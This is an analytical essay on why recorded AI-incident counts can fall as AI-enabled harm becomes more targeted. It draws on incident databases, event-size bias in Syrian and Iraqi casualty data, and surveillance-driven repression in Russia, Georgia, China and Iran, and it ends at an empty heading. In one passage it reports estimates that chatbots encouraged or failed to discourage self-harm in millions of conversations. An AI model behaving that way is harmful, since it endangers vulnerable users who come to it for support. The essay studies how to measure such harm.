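# Measuring AI-enabled harms that become less visible as they become more precise

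## Counting harms from AI and the problem of hidden cases

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Several organisations keep public lists of these incidents, and journalists and researchers use the yearly totals as evidence of whether harm from AI is rising or falling. The totals can include only incidents that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported. When abusers use AI to choose their victims more carefully, fewer people witness each abuse, so the totals may fall while the harm grows.

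For example, when police beat a crowd in a city square, hundreds of people see it and many film it. If police run footage of the same crowd through face recognition software, they can identify one organiser and detain that person at home a few days later, and the only witness may be a flatmate.

Police in Moscow moved some way in this direction during 2021. *Hard knocks* (2021), by the Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that they detained about 1,000 people in January at rallies for the imprisoned opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Officials put as many as 28 people into cells meant for eight. At the Moscow rally of 21 April the police arrested only about 60 people, but they then began visiting people at home. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights project OVD-Info, counts more than a hundred further detentions in the city within a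 week. Police came to the dormitory room of one detainee, a student named Artem Pugachev, on a Sunday morning. The court saw footage of people walking past an ordinary street camera, which froze when he turned his face towards it, and gave him ten days in jail.

Arrests at the rallies fell by 94 per cent between January and April. Adding the later detentions brings the April figure to at least 160, which is still far below January's, so detentions did fall, but by less than the street count suggested. Even the fuller figure is incomplete, because OVD-Info learned of many cases from detainees who came to it for help, and a detainee who told nobody would not be counted.

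### Recorded counts and actual harm

A *recorded count* is the number of harmful events that enter a given database or report in a period, such as the bicycle thefts in a city's police figures for one year. *Actual harm* is the number of harmful events that occurred, recorded or not, so it includes bicycle thefts that nobody reported. Neither number measures how bad each event was. That matters in the Moscow case, because Dmitry Piskunov, a lawyer at OVD-Info, told Meduza that visits to a few participants, picked seemingly at random, demoralised the public more than rough arrests at a protest did.

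*Detection probability* is the chance that a harmful event of a given kind enters the record. It is high for a stolen car, since insurers usually want a police report, and low for a stolen bicycle lamp. *Selective visibility* means that some kinds of harm are much more likely than others to enter the record. Because of it, a city that relied on police figures alone would overestimate how common car theft is relative to lamp theft.

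*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as how many bicycles are parked on the street or how often people use an AI system. If twice as many people cycle to work, thefts may double even though no bicycle is at greater risk.

*Broad harm* is abuse that affects many people with little selection, such as shelling a district or sending a fraudulent email to a million addresses. *Precise harm* is abuse aimed at chosen individuals, such as a phone call in which a swindler uses a cloned voice to pose as a particular woman's grandson. Thousands of people can report the mass email, but only the woman can report the call, and she may be too ashamed to do so or may never realise that the voice was artificial. An abuse with one victim usually has fewer witnesses than an abuse with thousands and is easier for the abuser to conceal, although some precise harms are widely reported,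 such as the murder of a famous journalist.

### Incident databases and their totals

An AI incident database collects reports of harm from AI systems and groups the coverage of each event into one entry. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Contributors submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. Alleged harms and near misses both qualify. The database held 1,460 incidents by the middle of 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs its own monitor, which uses software to collect and sort news in many languages.

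The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the latest yearly totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. Until 2022 the yearly number had stayed below 100. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. The two sources collect and count news differently, which is one reason to be careful with either figure. The totals also change after publication because editors keep adding incidents to past years.

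These numbers are widely cited. Stanford HAI listed the rise from 233 to 362 among the main findings of its chapter on responsible AI. The data publisher Our World in Data charts the series up to 2024 in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), and warns that the figures are probably too low because they rely on media reports. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk in companies, government, civil society and universities, and found consistent demand for trends showing which harms were increasing.

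News reports often interpret the trend in incident counts. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME, Booth (2026) began by observing that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer over the past year. As evidence, he cited the database's figures of a 50 per cent year-on-year rise from 2022 to 2024 and more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Later in the article, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributed the rise partly to closer media attention to AI and said that all reporting combined covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. In *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the trade publication Help Net Security instead interpreted the increase from 233 to 362 incidents as a sign that AI systems are now present in more places.

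So people have variously interpreted the same rise as growing harm, growing attention or growing use. It may well be all three, and the total alone does not show how much each contributes. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, in general, a raw count mixes people's readiness to report, how widely AI systems are used, and the frequency of harm per use.

In their main worked example, they estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025 seeking a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations thus rose by about two thirds, while the risk in any one conversation fell. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to every chatbot on the market. Even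 so, they are far larger than the counts in the AI Incident Database, which had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, though a few of those twelve were general reports covering many cases.

### Why compare AI misuse with state repression?

Mengesha and colleagues borrowed their approach from epidemiology, where researchers are used to incomplete reporting and populations of unknown size. The analogy suits accidents and malfunctions better than deliberate abuse, because attackers, unlike viruses, can choose victims whose cases are less likely to be counted. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing that attackers "declare nothing" and that failed attacks go unreported. When they tried their method on cyberattacks and on deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

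Political scientists who study repression have studied deliberate abusers from the start. Repression is a state's use or threat of coercion against people who oppose or might oppose it. A government can try to silence its opponents in several ways, some of which leave far more witnesses than others.

Georgia is a recent case. AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Georgian surveillance, *Seen and Silenced*, describes how police met the mass protests of late 2024 with water cannon, rubber bullets and beatings. The Public Defender recorded 282 cases of physical abuse, but protesters kept returning. Later, people the authorities had identified from camera footage weeks or months earlier began receiving fines of 5,000 lari, about €1,620. Attendance then fell. The government had also tightened the assembly laws and seized the accounts of the funds that paid protesters' fines, so nobody can say how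 much the cameras contributed to the decline. But a monitor who counted only injuries could have missed the new pressure on protesters. Penalties are also hard to count because the interior ministry publishes so few statistics. Human Rights Watch, in *Georgia* (2025), could not determine how many protesters the ministry had punished.

Governments also have reasons to hide what they do. *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, by Titova, Canen and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of a regime that decides whether to repress activists and whether to conceal the repression. The public learns from visible repression that an organised opposition exists, which may lead more people to protest. When concealment becomes easier, the regime conceals more and has more reason to repress, so visible repression can fall while total repression rises.

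The reluctance to leave traces shows up in court cases. OVD-Info found only six lower-court rulings in Russian protest cases from 2021 that mentioned face recognition or something like it, and in four of them the mention came from the defence. Nika Simonishvili, a Georgian lawyer, told AlgorithmWatch that a prosecutor let slip during a hearing that her side used artificial intelligence. A colleague grabbed her arm and told her to be quiet, and the prosecutor then said that they used "a special program".

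Abusers change their behavior when they are watched. Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that President Putin's advisers had wanted a calm evening on 21 April 2021, so that scenes from the rally would not push his annual speech out of the news. A source close to the police disagreed and said officers had the same orders as always. Titova and colleagues point out that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses ratings from the monitoring group Freedom House when it decides which countries qualify for assistance. A regime that hides its repression may therefore keep both its reputation and its aid. Similarly, if spam filters catch their mass emails, fraudsters have reason to target a few well-researched victims instead.

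The comparison is imperfect, which limits how far the methods carry over. A student of repression can usually treat the state as a single actor with a fairly stable aim. AI misuse involves many kinds of abuser, including fraudsters, propagandists, governments and people who make sexual images of their classmates. Their motives and budgets differ, and some want publicity. Often nobody knows which system they used. Booth reported that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. A lot of harm from AI also involves no abuser, as when a self-driving car fails to detect a cyclist, and arguments about how abusers conceal harm are of little use in those cases.

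Repression and AI misuse also differ in who holds the evidence. Researchers on repression have sometimes gained access to secret files years after the events, as happened with the records of Guatemala's National Police. Private companies hold much of the evidence about AI misuse. They know how many people use their systems and can see some of what those people ask for, which outsiders mostly cannot. The European Union and California require certain developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires those reports to be published. Companies occasionally release useful data voluntarily, which secret police forces rarely do. The estimate of harmful chatbot conversations was possible because OpenAI chose to publish the share of its users who showed signs of suicidal planning.

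Most attention so far has gone to rising totals, but counts of some harms are already falling. Booth reported that researchers used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type of harm. They found that entries on AI-generated misinformation and on discrimination decreased in 2025, while entries on malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The sorting tool has not yet been fully validated. If it is right, misinformation entries may have fallen because there was less misinformation, because journalists tired of the subject, or because readers stopped recognising AI-generated misinformation. The count alone cannot show whether harm fell.

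## How recorded harm can fall while actual harm rises

Recorded harm can fall while actual harm rises, even if the people who keep the database work the same way each year. This happens when abusers switch from harms that are often recorded to harms that rarely are.

### The arithmetic of a misleading count

Suppose that a year brings B broad events and P precise events. A broad event enters the record with probability b, and a precise event with a smaller probability p. Actual harm is B + P, while the recorded count is, on average,

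bB + pP

Now suppose that broad events fall by F the next year and precise events rise by G. Actual harm rises if G is larger than F. The record loses bF entries and gains pG, so the count falls if pG is smaller than bF. Both happen together when

1 < G/F < b/p

For recorded harm to fall while actual harm rises, more than one but fewer than b/p precise events have to replace each broad event that stops. If the two classes were equally easy to detect, b/p would be 1 and no shift between them could meet this condition.

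The numbers in this table are invented. Broad events have a 30 per cent chance of being recorded, and precise events have a 2 per cent chance.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad events | 1,000 | 400 |
| Precise events | 200 | 1,500 |
| Actual harm | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Broad events in the record | 300 | 120 |
| Precise events in the record | 4 | 30 |
| Recorded count | 304 | 150 |

The count halves while actual harm rises by 58 per cent. Broad events fall by 600 and precise events rise by 1,300, so G/F is about 2.2, well within the range from 1 to 15. Precise events would have to reach 9,200 before the count returned to 304. The record also misrepresents which kind of harm is more common. In the second year, precise events make up 79 per cent of the harm but only 20 per cent of the entries.

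Adding B and P treats every event as equally bad. If one precise event does as much damage as w broad ones, total damage rises when G/F is larger than 1/w, and the range becomes 1/w to b/p. A scam that takes someone's savings may do far more damage than a mass email that most people delete, which would make w large and the range wider. Shelling a district does far more damage than one arrest, so w is small and the range is narrower. If the shelling does at least 15 times as much damage as the arrest, the count cannot fall while total damage rises, given the probabilities in the table.

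Something like this reversal seems to have happened in the Syrian war. *Why Just Counting the Dead in Syria Won't Bring Them Justice* (Ball, 2016) describes how Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and his colleagues estimated the number of unrecorded killings from how often the same death appeared on several organisations' lists. In the governorate of Hama, recorded killings fell between December 2012 and January 2013 while the estimated total rose. In neighbouring Homs, recorded killings and the estimated total moved in the same direction.

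Ball offers two explanations for Hama. Fighting may have kept observers out, or secret executions may have increased. Only an increase in secret executions would be a shift towards precise harm, because keeping observers out could have reduced detection of killings of every kind. The rise in the total is also an estimate that depends on a statistical model.

### Why precise harm leaves fewer records

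The number of victims is one reason for the gap between b and p. If each victim leads to a report with probability r, and the reports are independent of one another, an event with n victims stays out of the record only when all n reports fail to appear. It therefore enters the record with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 2 per cent, one event that harms 100 people has an 87 per cent chance of entering the record. If an abuser instead harms 100 people one at a time, about two of those 100 events enter the record.

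Whether the recorded total falls depends on whether the database counts victims or events. On average, a count of victims would fall from about 87 to two, while a count of events would rise from about one to two. The event count would fall only if fewer than about 43 single-victim events replaced the large one. Fewer people would then suffer, so the total harm would be greater only if each victim suffered much more. The two-class formula works for people as well as for events, provided that B and P are in the same unit as the count.

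Researchers who study wars call the general pattern event size bias. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) defines it as a difference in how likely events are to be reported, depending on their size. The paper contrasts the bombing of a market, which draws many news organisations, with the killing of one person at night by attackers who hide the body. The victim's family may be too frightened to tell anyone.

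Price and Ball compared four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias, but three show very little violence before or after. The fourth, from the Violations Documentation Centre, shows killings rising month after month for a year beforehand. An analyst who had only the other three would have taken the May peak for an isolated event.

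*WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts, 2013) measured the bias towards large incidents in a record of deaths in Iraq. Iraq Body Count lists violent civilian deaths from press reports and other public sources. In 2010 WikiLeaks published the US military's internal incident log, which gave researchers a second list for comparison. The researchers drew a systematic random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from the log and looked for each one in Iraq Body Count. They found likely matches for 17.4 per cent of incidents that killed one person and for 94.1 per cent of those that killed 20 or more. Iraq Body Count contained about 24 per cent of the incidents but 46 per cent of the deaths.

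Researchers dispute the size of the bias. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) describes an earlier comparison in which the project's own researchers found that 73.5 per cent of the deaths in single-victim incidents were already on their list. Much of the disagreement concerns entries that give a total number of bodies without names. One entry records 35 bodies found around Baghdad on 1 November 2006, and the project's researchers matched it to 27 separate military reports. Ball and Price, in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, think the project accepted too many such matches, because nobody can tell whether the entries and the reports describe the same bodies. They also think Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some genuine matches.

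When the project's researchers required a separate entry for each incident, their rate for single deaths dropped to 28.5 per cent, much closer to the 17.4 per cent that Carpenter and colleagues found. All the researchers in the debate, including the project's own, accept that larger events are more likely to reach the list. Ball and Price add that in four months with fuller data, events with one victim had an average of 2.8 sources, while those with 15 or more victims had 12.5. If small events usually have few sources, more of them probably have none.

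The dispute matters because it affects the estimate of b/p. If the largest incidents stand for broad harm and single killings for precise harm, Carpenter and colleagues' figures put the ratio at about 5.4. The project's stricter matching gives about 3.4, and its looser matching gives about 1.4. At 1.4, a misleading trend could arise only under narrow conditions. All three ratios may be too low, since they describe only events that soldiers had logged. The project estimated that some 27,000 deaths on its own list were missing from the log, and killings missing from both lists were probably small events too.

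The project's figures also allow a rough check of the event-size formula. In the middle column below, r is 28.5 per cent, the rate for single deaths.

| Deaths in the incident | Formula | Iraq Body Count's match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 2–3 | 49–63% | 36% |
| 4–9 | 74–95% | 67% |
| 10–19 | 97–100% | 91% |
| 20 or more | 100% | 98.3% |

The formula correctly predicts that detection improves with size, but it overstates how quickly. Some of the gap could be due to chance, because the four lower groups had only 50 or 100 incidents each. Another likely reason is that reports are not independent. If no reporter can reach a village, all the victims of an attack there go unreported. The same may be true of AI harms, for instance when everyone a scam reaches is equally unlikely to recognise the fake.

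Detection also depends on where an event happens. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compares international news reports with Afghan military records that cover almost all insurgent attacks. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the news. In the news data, phone coverage therefore seemed to increase violence, but this effect disappeared in the military records.

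Weidmann then examined an earlier analysis of phones and violence in Africa and found that phones' apparent effect shrank as attacks became deadlier. One would expect this if the news covers the worst attacks with or without a phone signal. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* suggests a smaller problem. It examined African events from 2008 to 2010 and found that access to communication technology improved reporting only very slightly. However, it measured how precisely reports dated an event, so it could not account for events that nobody reported.

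Even when an event with few witnesses enters the record, its details may be wrong. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann compared the locations in news-based data with those in the military records and found larger errors away from densely populated areas.

### Four routes to invisibility

Harm can go uncounted because few people witness it, the abuser hides it, the victim never learns of it, or fear stops people from doing what the abuser would have punished. These causes often overlap, but they require different kinds of evidence.

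Harm with few witnesses, such as a phone scam, may go unrecorded even if nobody tries to hide it. Making it easier for victims to complain would raise r and bring more of these cases into the record.

Abusers who deliberately hide harm can respond to such improvements. Mexico may be a current example. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that recorded violence involving armed groups was 19 per cent lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. It argues that pressure from the security forces has pushed criminal groups towards less visible violence, and that this has added to forced disappearances. Police usually open a file when a murder victim's body is found, but when someone disappears, there may be only a family that does not know what happened.

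Vision of Humanity's *Ahead of World Cup, Mexico Posts Its Biggest Peace Gains on Record* likewise reports falling homicides alongside a growing number of missing people, more than 113,000 since 2010. Officials can also hide killings. According to Mexico News Daily's *Is security in Mexico improving or are the numbers being manipulated?*, a 2025 report from Ibero University suggested that some murder victims may have been counted in other official categories, such as disappearances or unidentified bodies. But homicides may also have actually fallen. The West Point analysis did not test what caused the changes, and a rise in missing people does not show how many of them were murdered.

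Some victims never learn that anyone has harmed them. Mengesha and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern. The applicants know only that they did not get a loan. In the event-size formula, r is then zero, so the chance of a record is also zero, whether the model harms ten people or a million. Victims of covert surveillance may not know they have been harmed either. Titova and colleagues note that discriminatory police surveillance in the United States and Japan came to light only when someone leaked classified documents.

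Deterrence differs from the other routes because no event takes place. A student who has seen her classmates fined may stay at home during the next protest, so the police have nobody to fine. Another student may delete all her photographs because boys at her school have been making fake nudes of other girls. Neither case adds to B or P, so even perfect detection would find nothing. If actual harm is measured as a number of events, it would fall along with the recorded count, even though both students have lost something. Titova and colleagues include this loss in their model of how regimes repress and conceal.

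### When the count rises and harm falls

Recorded harm can just as easily rise while actual harm falls. Suppose that, after the second year of the invented example, a new hotline makes it easier for victims to report, and p rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Over the following year, precise events fall from 1,500 to 1,000, while broad events stay at 400. Actual harm falls from 1,900 to 1,400 events, but the recorded count rises from 150 to 220.

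Titova and colleagues describe the same possibility for repression. If observers get better at finding abuses faster than a regime gets better at hiding them, visible repression may rise while total repression falls. Donors who relied on visible repression could punish a government that was improving and reward one that was getting worse. Stricter definitions of abuse can also raise the count. Similarly, an AI company that begins to search seriously for misuse of its products may look worse than a competitor that does not search.

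A change in abusers' methods can produce this error even when detection stays the same. When abusers return from precise to broad harm, the recorded count rises while actual harm falls if the drop in precise events is larger than the rise in broad ones but less than b/p times as large. In the reverse of the invented example, entries would rise from 150 to 304, which would look like a crisis even though actual harm had fallen.

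### When a bias cancels out and when it does not

Researchers often defend incomplete data by arguing that they can still show a trend. Suppose a database records the same share d of all events each year. If actual harm is H1 in the first year and H2 in the second, the counts are dH1 and dH2. Dividing the second count by the first removes d and leaves the true ratio H2/H1. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they write that stable biases "cancel out" between periods, assuming the method of measurement stays fixed.

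The method did stay fixed in the invented example, since b and p were the same in both years. Yet the share of all events that entered the record fell from 25 per cent to 8 per cent, because abusers had moved to the class with the lower probability. When the share changes from d1 to d2, the ratio of the counts is

(d2/d1) × (H2/H1)

Here harm grew by a factor of 1.58, but the share of it that was recorded fell to 0.31 of its earlier level, so recorded harm fell to 0.49 of its earlier level (1.58 × 0.31), or about half. Using the same method throughout therefore doesn't make recorded totals comparable over time unless broad and precise harm are equally easy to detect or the mix of the two stays the same.

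Price and Ball call the recorded share the coverage rate, and point out that anyone who compares months or regions using raw data assumes the rate is the same in each. This assumption can fail over long periods as well as short ones. In *First Things First*, Gohdes and Price (2013) re-examined a leading dataset on battle deaths, produced by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and concluded that it could not clearly show whether such deaths had risen or fallen since the Second World War.

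In Weidmann's study, mobile phone coverage was the suspected cause of violence, but it also changed the chance that violence would reach the news. An abuser's choice of method likewise affects both how much harm occurs and how much of it anyone sees.

Mengesha and colleagues reduce the risk by asking narrow questions, such as how often chatbots fail to discourage self-harm, so that each estimate covers fairly similar events. Counting broad and precise harm separately does the same for a database. In the example, broad entries fall by 60 per cent, from 300 to 120, and precise entries grow to seven and a half times their earlier number, from 4 to 30. The actual numbers of broad and precise events changed in the same proportions.

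Separate counts are still unreliable. Editors need enough detail to classify each case, and a starting figure as low as four could easily have been two or seven by chance. The counts also mislead if abusers within a class get better at avoiding detection. If p had dropped from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent between the two years, the 1,500 precise events would have produced three entries, one fewer than the year before.

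## How surveillance makes repression more targeted

A government can switch from broad to precise harm only if it knows whom to target. Suppose that ten people in a town of 1,000 are organising a protest and the police don't know which ten. If officers arrest 100 residents at random, they will on average catch one organiser and anger the families of 99 other people. The government may do better to build the town a clinic and hope that this persuades most people not to protest. If the police can read the organisers' messages, they can arrest only those ten, and the government doesn't have to pay for a clinic.

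Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, develops this reasoning into a theory of how dictators use digital surveillance. People hide their opinions when honesty is dangerous, so a dictator cannot easily tell radical opponents from moderate ones. Welfare and public services, which reach both groups, won't win over the radicals but may satisfy enough moderates to keep a protest from growing. As the chance of identifying the radicals rises, arresting them becomes cheaper than pleasing everyone. Xu therefore predicts that surveillance will increase targeted repression and reduce spending on welfare and public services. The theory covers stable dictatorships that cannot rely on oil or similar revenues. Such governments rarely use mass violence for everyday control, because it damages the economy and can provoke the uprising it is meant to prevent.

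Targeted repression can be much milder than arrest. Xu cites Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It circulated their names through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program called Maisanta. Economists later found that the earnings of people on the list dropped by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Someone who lost a job might never learn that the list was the reason.

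In her dissertation, *Repression in the digital age*, the political scientist Anita Gohdes argues that a government at war can cut off the internet to stop its opponents from coordinating, or leave it on and monitor what they write. Cutting it off also deprives the government of information about individuals. She therefore expects targeted violence where people are online and indiscriminate violence where they are not.

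### Internet access and killings in Syria

Gohdes tested this on killings by the Syrian regime. She presented early results in a talk, *Information Control & State Repression* (2014), using a database of 191,369 documented killings between March 2011 and April 2014. To separate targeted from untargeted killings in about 60,000 records, she used a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Descriptions of arrest, torture, execution or tied hands indicated a targeted killing, while shelling, mortar fire or a child victim indicated an untargeted one. According to Dabbagh's (2025) review of Gohdes's later book, Gohdes trained the classifier on hand-coded records and then applied it to the rest.

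She compared the results with internet access in Syria's 14 governorates from June 2013 to April 2014, grading access as full, often, sporadic or none. About 1 in 4 killings was targeted where landline broadband was fully available, compared with fewer than 1 in 10 where there was none.

The published article, *Repression Technology* (2020), reports the same pattern: repression was more targeted where access was better, and violence was more indiscriminate where access was limited. By then the data covered a longer period, and *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020) describes more than 65,000 lethal attacks on civilians between 2013 and 2015. The figures of 1 in 4 and under 1 in 10 are best treated as early estimates for eleven months of the war.

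They are also shares, so they do not show where the regime singled out more people. A governorate with 25 targeted killings out of 100 and another with 25 out of 300 would fit the pattern, even though both had the same number of targeted killings.

Selective visibility could also produce some of the gap. Suppose a quarter of killings were targeted everywhere, but in places without internet a targeted killing was only a third as likely as a shelling death to be recorded. Targeted killings would then make up 10 per cent of recorded killings there, close to what Gohdes found. She was aware of this danger and used the overlap between several lists to estimate how many killings nobody had documented. But the estimates she showed in the talk run from July 2012 to June 2013, so they barely overlap with her data on internet access.

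Control of territory is another possible explanation. Dyer and colleagues report that Damascus and Latakia largely stayed connected, while shutdowns were more frequent in opposition-held areas. A regime can arrest people where it has police stations, and is more likely to shell places where it has none. In an interview with Myers West (2015), in *Syria*, Gohdes suggested that the regime may also have given its supporters internet access as a reward. The Syrian data therefore fit the idea that surveillance helps a state choose its victims, but they do not isolate its effect.

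### Did the shutdowns hide killings?

Gohdes also studied nationwide internet outages in *Pulling the plug* (2015), which compares their timing with daily killings by the government between March 2011 and September 2013. The government killed significantly more people during outages, particularly in regions where its forces were fighting the opposition directly. She argues that the regime cut communications as part of its military offensives, to keep opposition fighters from coordinating.

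One outage, in late 2012, may have had another cause. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told the magazine *Wired* that American hackers had brought the network down by accident. Gohdes told the EFF, an American digital rights group, that excluding this outage made little difference to her results.

A regime might also cut the internet to hide massacres. If that worked, a larger share of killings should have gone undocumented on days without internet. Gohdes estimated this share for days with and without access and found no systematic change, as she wrote for Good Authority. She added that the regime might have tried to hide killings and failed. Either way, better concealment does not explain the pattern in Syria, and the rise in killings during outages probably did not result from changes in how completely killings were recorded.

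The result may not apply to other countries. Many groups were already documenting deaths in Syria when the outages began, which may have made killings there harder to hide. Dyer and colleagues write that when Iran cut off the internet during protests in November 2019, early counts of the dead were far too low and Amnesty International needed six months to identify 304 victims. Iran cut off the internet again on 8 January 2026, and the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) concludes that the shutdown concealed a sharp increase in violence.

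Not every communications outage during an attack results from a deliberate order. Communications failed repeatedly in Syria's Sweida governorate between 12 and 20 July 2025, during bombardment, killings and abductions. Syrians for Truth and Justice's *Internet Shutdowns and the Weaponization of Communications During the July 2025 Attacks* (2026) distinguishes outages that look centrally organised from those that damaged equipment could have caused.

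### Police databases and cameras in China

Xu tested his theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a national programme that gave local police new surveillance systems. The first phase connected population databases with identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted police in that person's home area, who went to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, and the police later added face recognition.

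Different places completed the work at different times, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design. This method compares the change in places that received a system with the change over the same period in places that did not. If security spending rose by 30 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. Xu found no difference between their earlier trends.

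About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005. County governments in those prefectures then spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than other county governments. A second model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, puts the difference at 3.6 per cent. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower limits.

Spending shows what the police could do, so Xu also counted political prisoners, using a US congressional commission's database with 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017. In the 660 counties that piloted the cameras, the number of prisoners recorded per county each year rose by about 0.1 more than elsewhere. The average county had only 0.13 a year, so Xu describes this as almost a doubling. Across all the pilot counties, it comes to about 60 extra recorded detentions a year. The effect remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and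 Beijing, where political arrests are most common.

By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Relative to other counties, those with the first-phase surveillance system spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. There was no clear effect on education spending. Welfare spending grew more slowly where surveillance was in place, but these figures do not show that governments cut it outright. The number of hospital beds also grew more slowly in counties with cameras, while the number of welfare centres was unaffected.

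The prisoner figures depend on cases that human rights organisations heard about. Xu's design corrects for some counties always being harder to monitor than others, but not for changes in reporting that begin when the cameras arrive. Xu notes that governments have reason to make targeted repression less visible. If they did so in the pilot counties, detentions rose by more than the records show, but if activists watched those counties more closely, detentions rose by less.

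### What recent reports on AI surveillance document

Xu's data end in 2017. Newer reports cover more advanced technology. Some show how officials used it and whom they harmed, but others document only that a government bought it.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) documents how Iran uses surveillance to enforce the wearing of the hijab. In April 2024 the authorities flew drones over Tehran and the south of the country to look for women without a hijab. They also reportedly installed face recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University of Technology. The investigators obtained a copy of Nazer, a mobile app that police officers and approved members of the public use to report uncovered women in vehicles. The user enters the number plate, place and time, and the car's owner immediately receives a text message warning that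 the police will impound the car if the message is ignored. An update in September 2024 extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

Judges relied on pictures from the police in some cases. They fined most of the women and sentenced some to flogging. One human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests of women in 2024 under the police campaign to enforce the dress code. That figure excludes women who received a text message or lost a car, which a passer-by would not have noticed. Precise harm can therefore reach a very large number of people, one at a time. But the app depends on human informers, and the report does not attribute the arrests to particular tools, so much of this evidence is about digital surveillance in general rather than AI specifically.

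The evidence from Africa is mainly about what governments have bought. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of 11 countries. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that the 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on surveillance of public places, including cameras with AI. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* reports that Nigeria alone spent more than $470 million.

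Bencherif writes that the cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and where people have protested, and that the researchers found little sign that crime had fallen. The researchers told the South China Morning Post that governments often used the systems against opposition politicians and activists. A camera's location is a clue to its purpose, but opposition parties also organise in busy city centres, where any police force would want cameras. Establishing abuse would require cases in which the footage led to an arrest or a threat. Bencherif argues that such cases may be rare because people who know that cameras can identify them stay home, and this deterrence leaves no event to record.

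### When targeting is inaccurate

Some researchers doubt that AI can make repression precise. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, whose treatment may cause a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents.

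Anastasopoulos and Lian base their arithmetic on the rarity of serious opponents. Suppose that a system scans a million people, ten of whom are serious opponents, and classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only one person in 100,000 but miss half of the opponents, leaving the police with about ten innocent people and five opponents to investigate. Better software can improve both figures, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it cannot remove the trade-off, because people change their slang, leave their phones at home or wear masks, and local officials alter the data to please their superiors.

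They accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to find or confirm that person. Their objection therefore applies less to the evidence above. The Chinese police were tracking petitioners already on a blacklist, and the Moscow police were looking for people whom cameras had filmed at a rally. Neither task required predictions about large numbers of strangers. The objection is stronger against claims that AI can find dissidents before they have done anything.

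Even accurate targeting can attract attention if it affects enough people. In 2022 depositors at failing rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan planned to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how such episodes added to the public anger that led to nationwide protests that November.

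Air strikes can do far more visible harm than arrests. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile struck a school in Minab. According to the UN mission's 2026 report, the strike reportedly killed more than 165 people, most of them apparently schoolgirls.

The strike is evidence about AI only if software helped choose the target, which the mission's brief account leaves unclear. If software did help, the strike would show that a targeting tool can cause broad harm with many witnesses. It would still be weak evidence about domestic repression, because a government that arrests one of its own citizens by mistake can usually release that person.

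### Does more targeting mean more harm?

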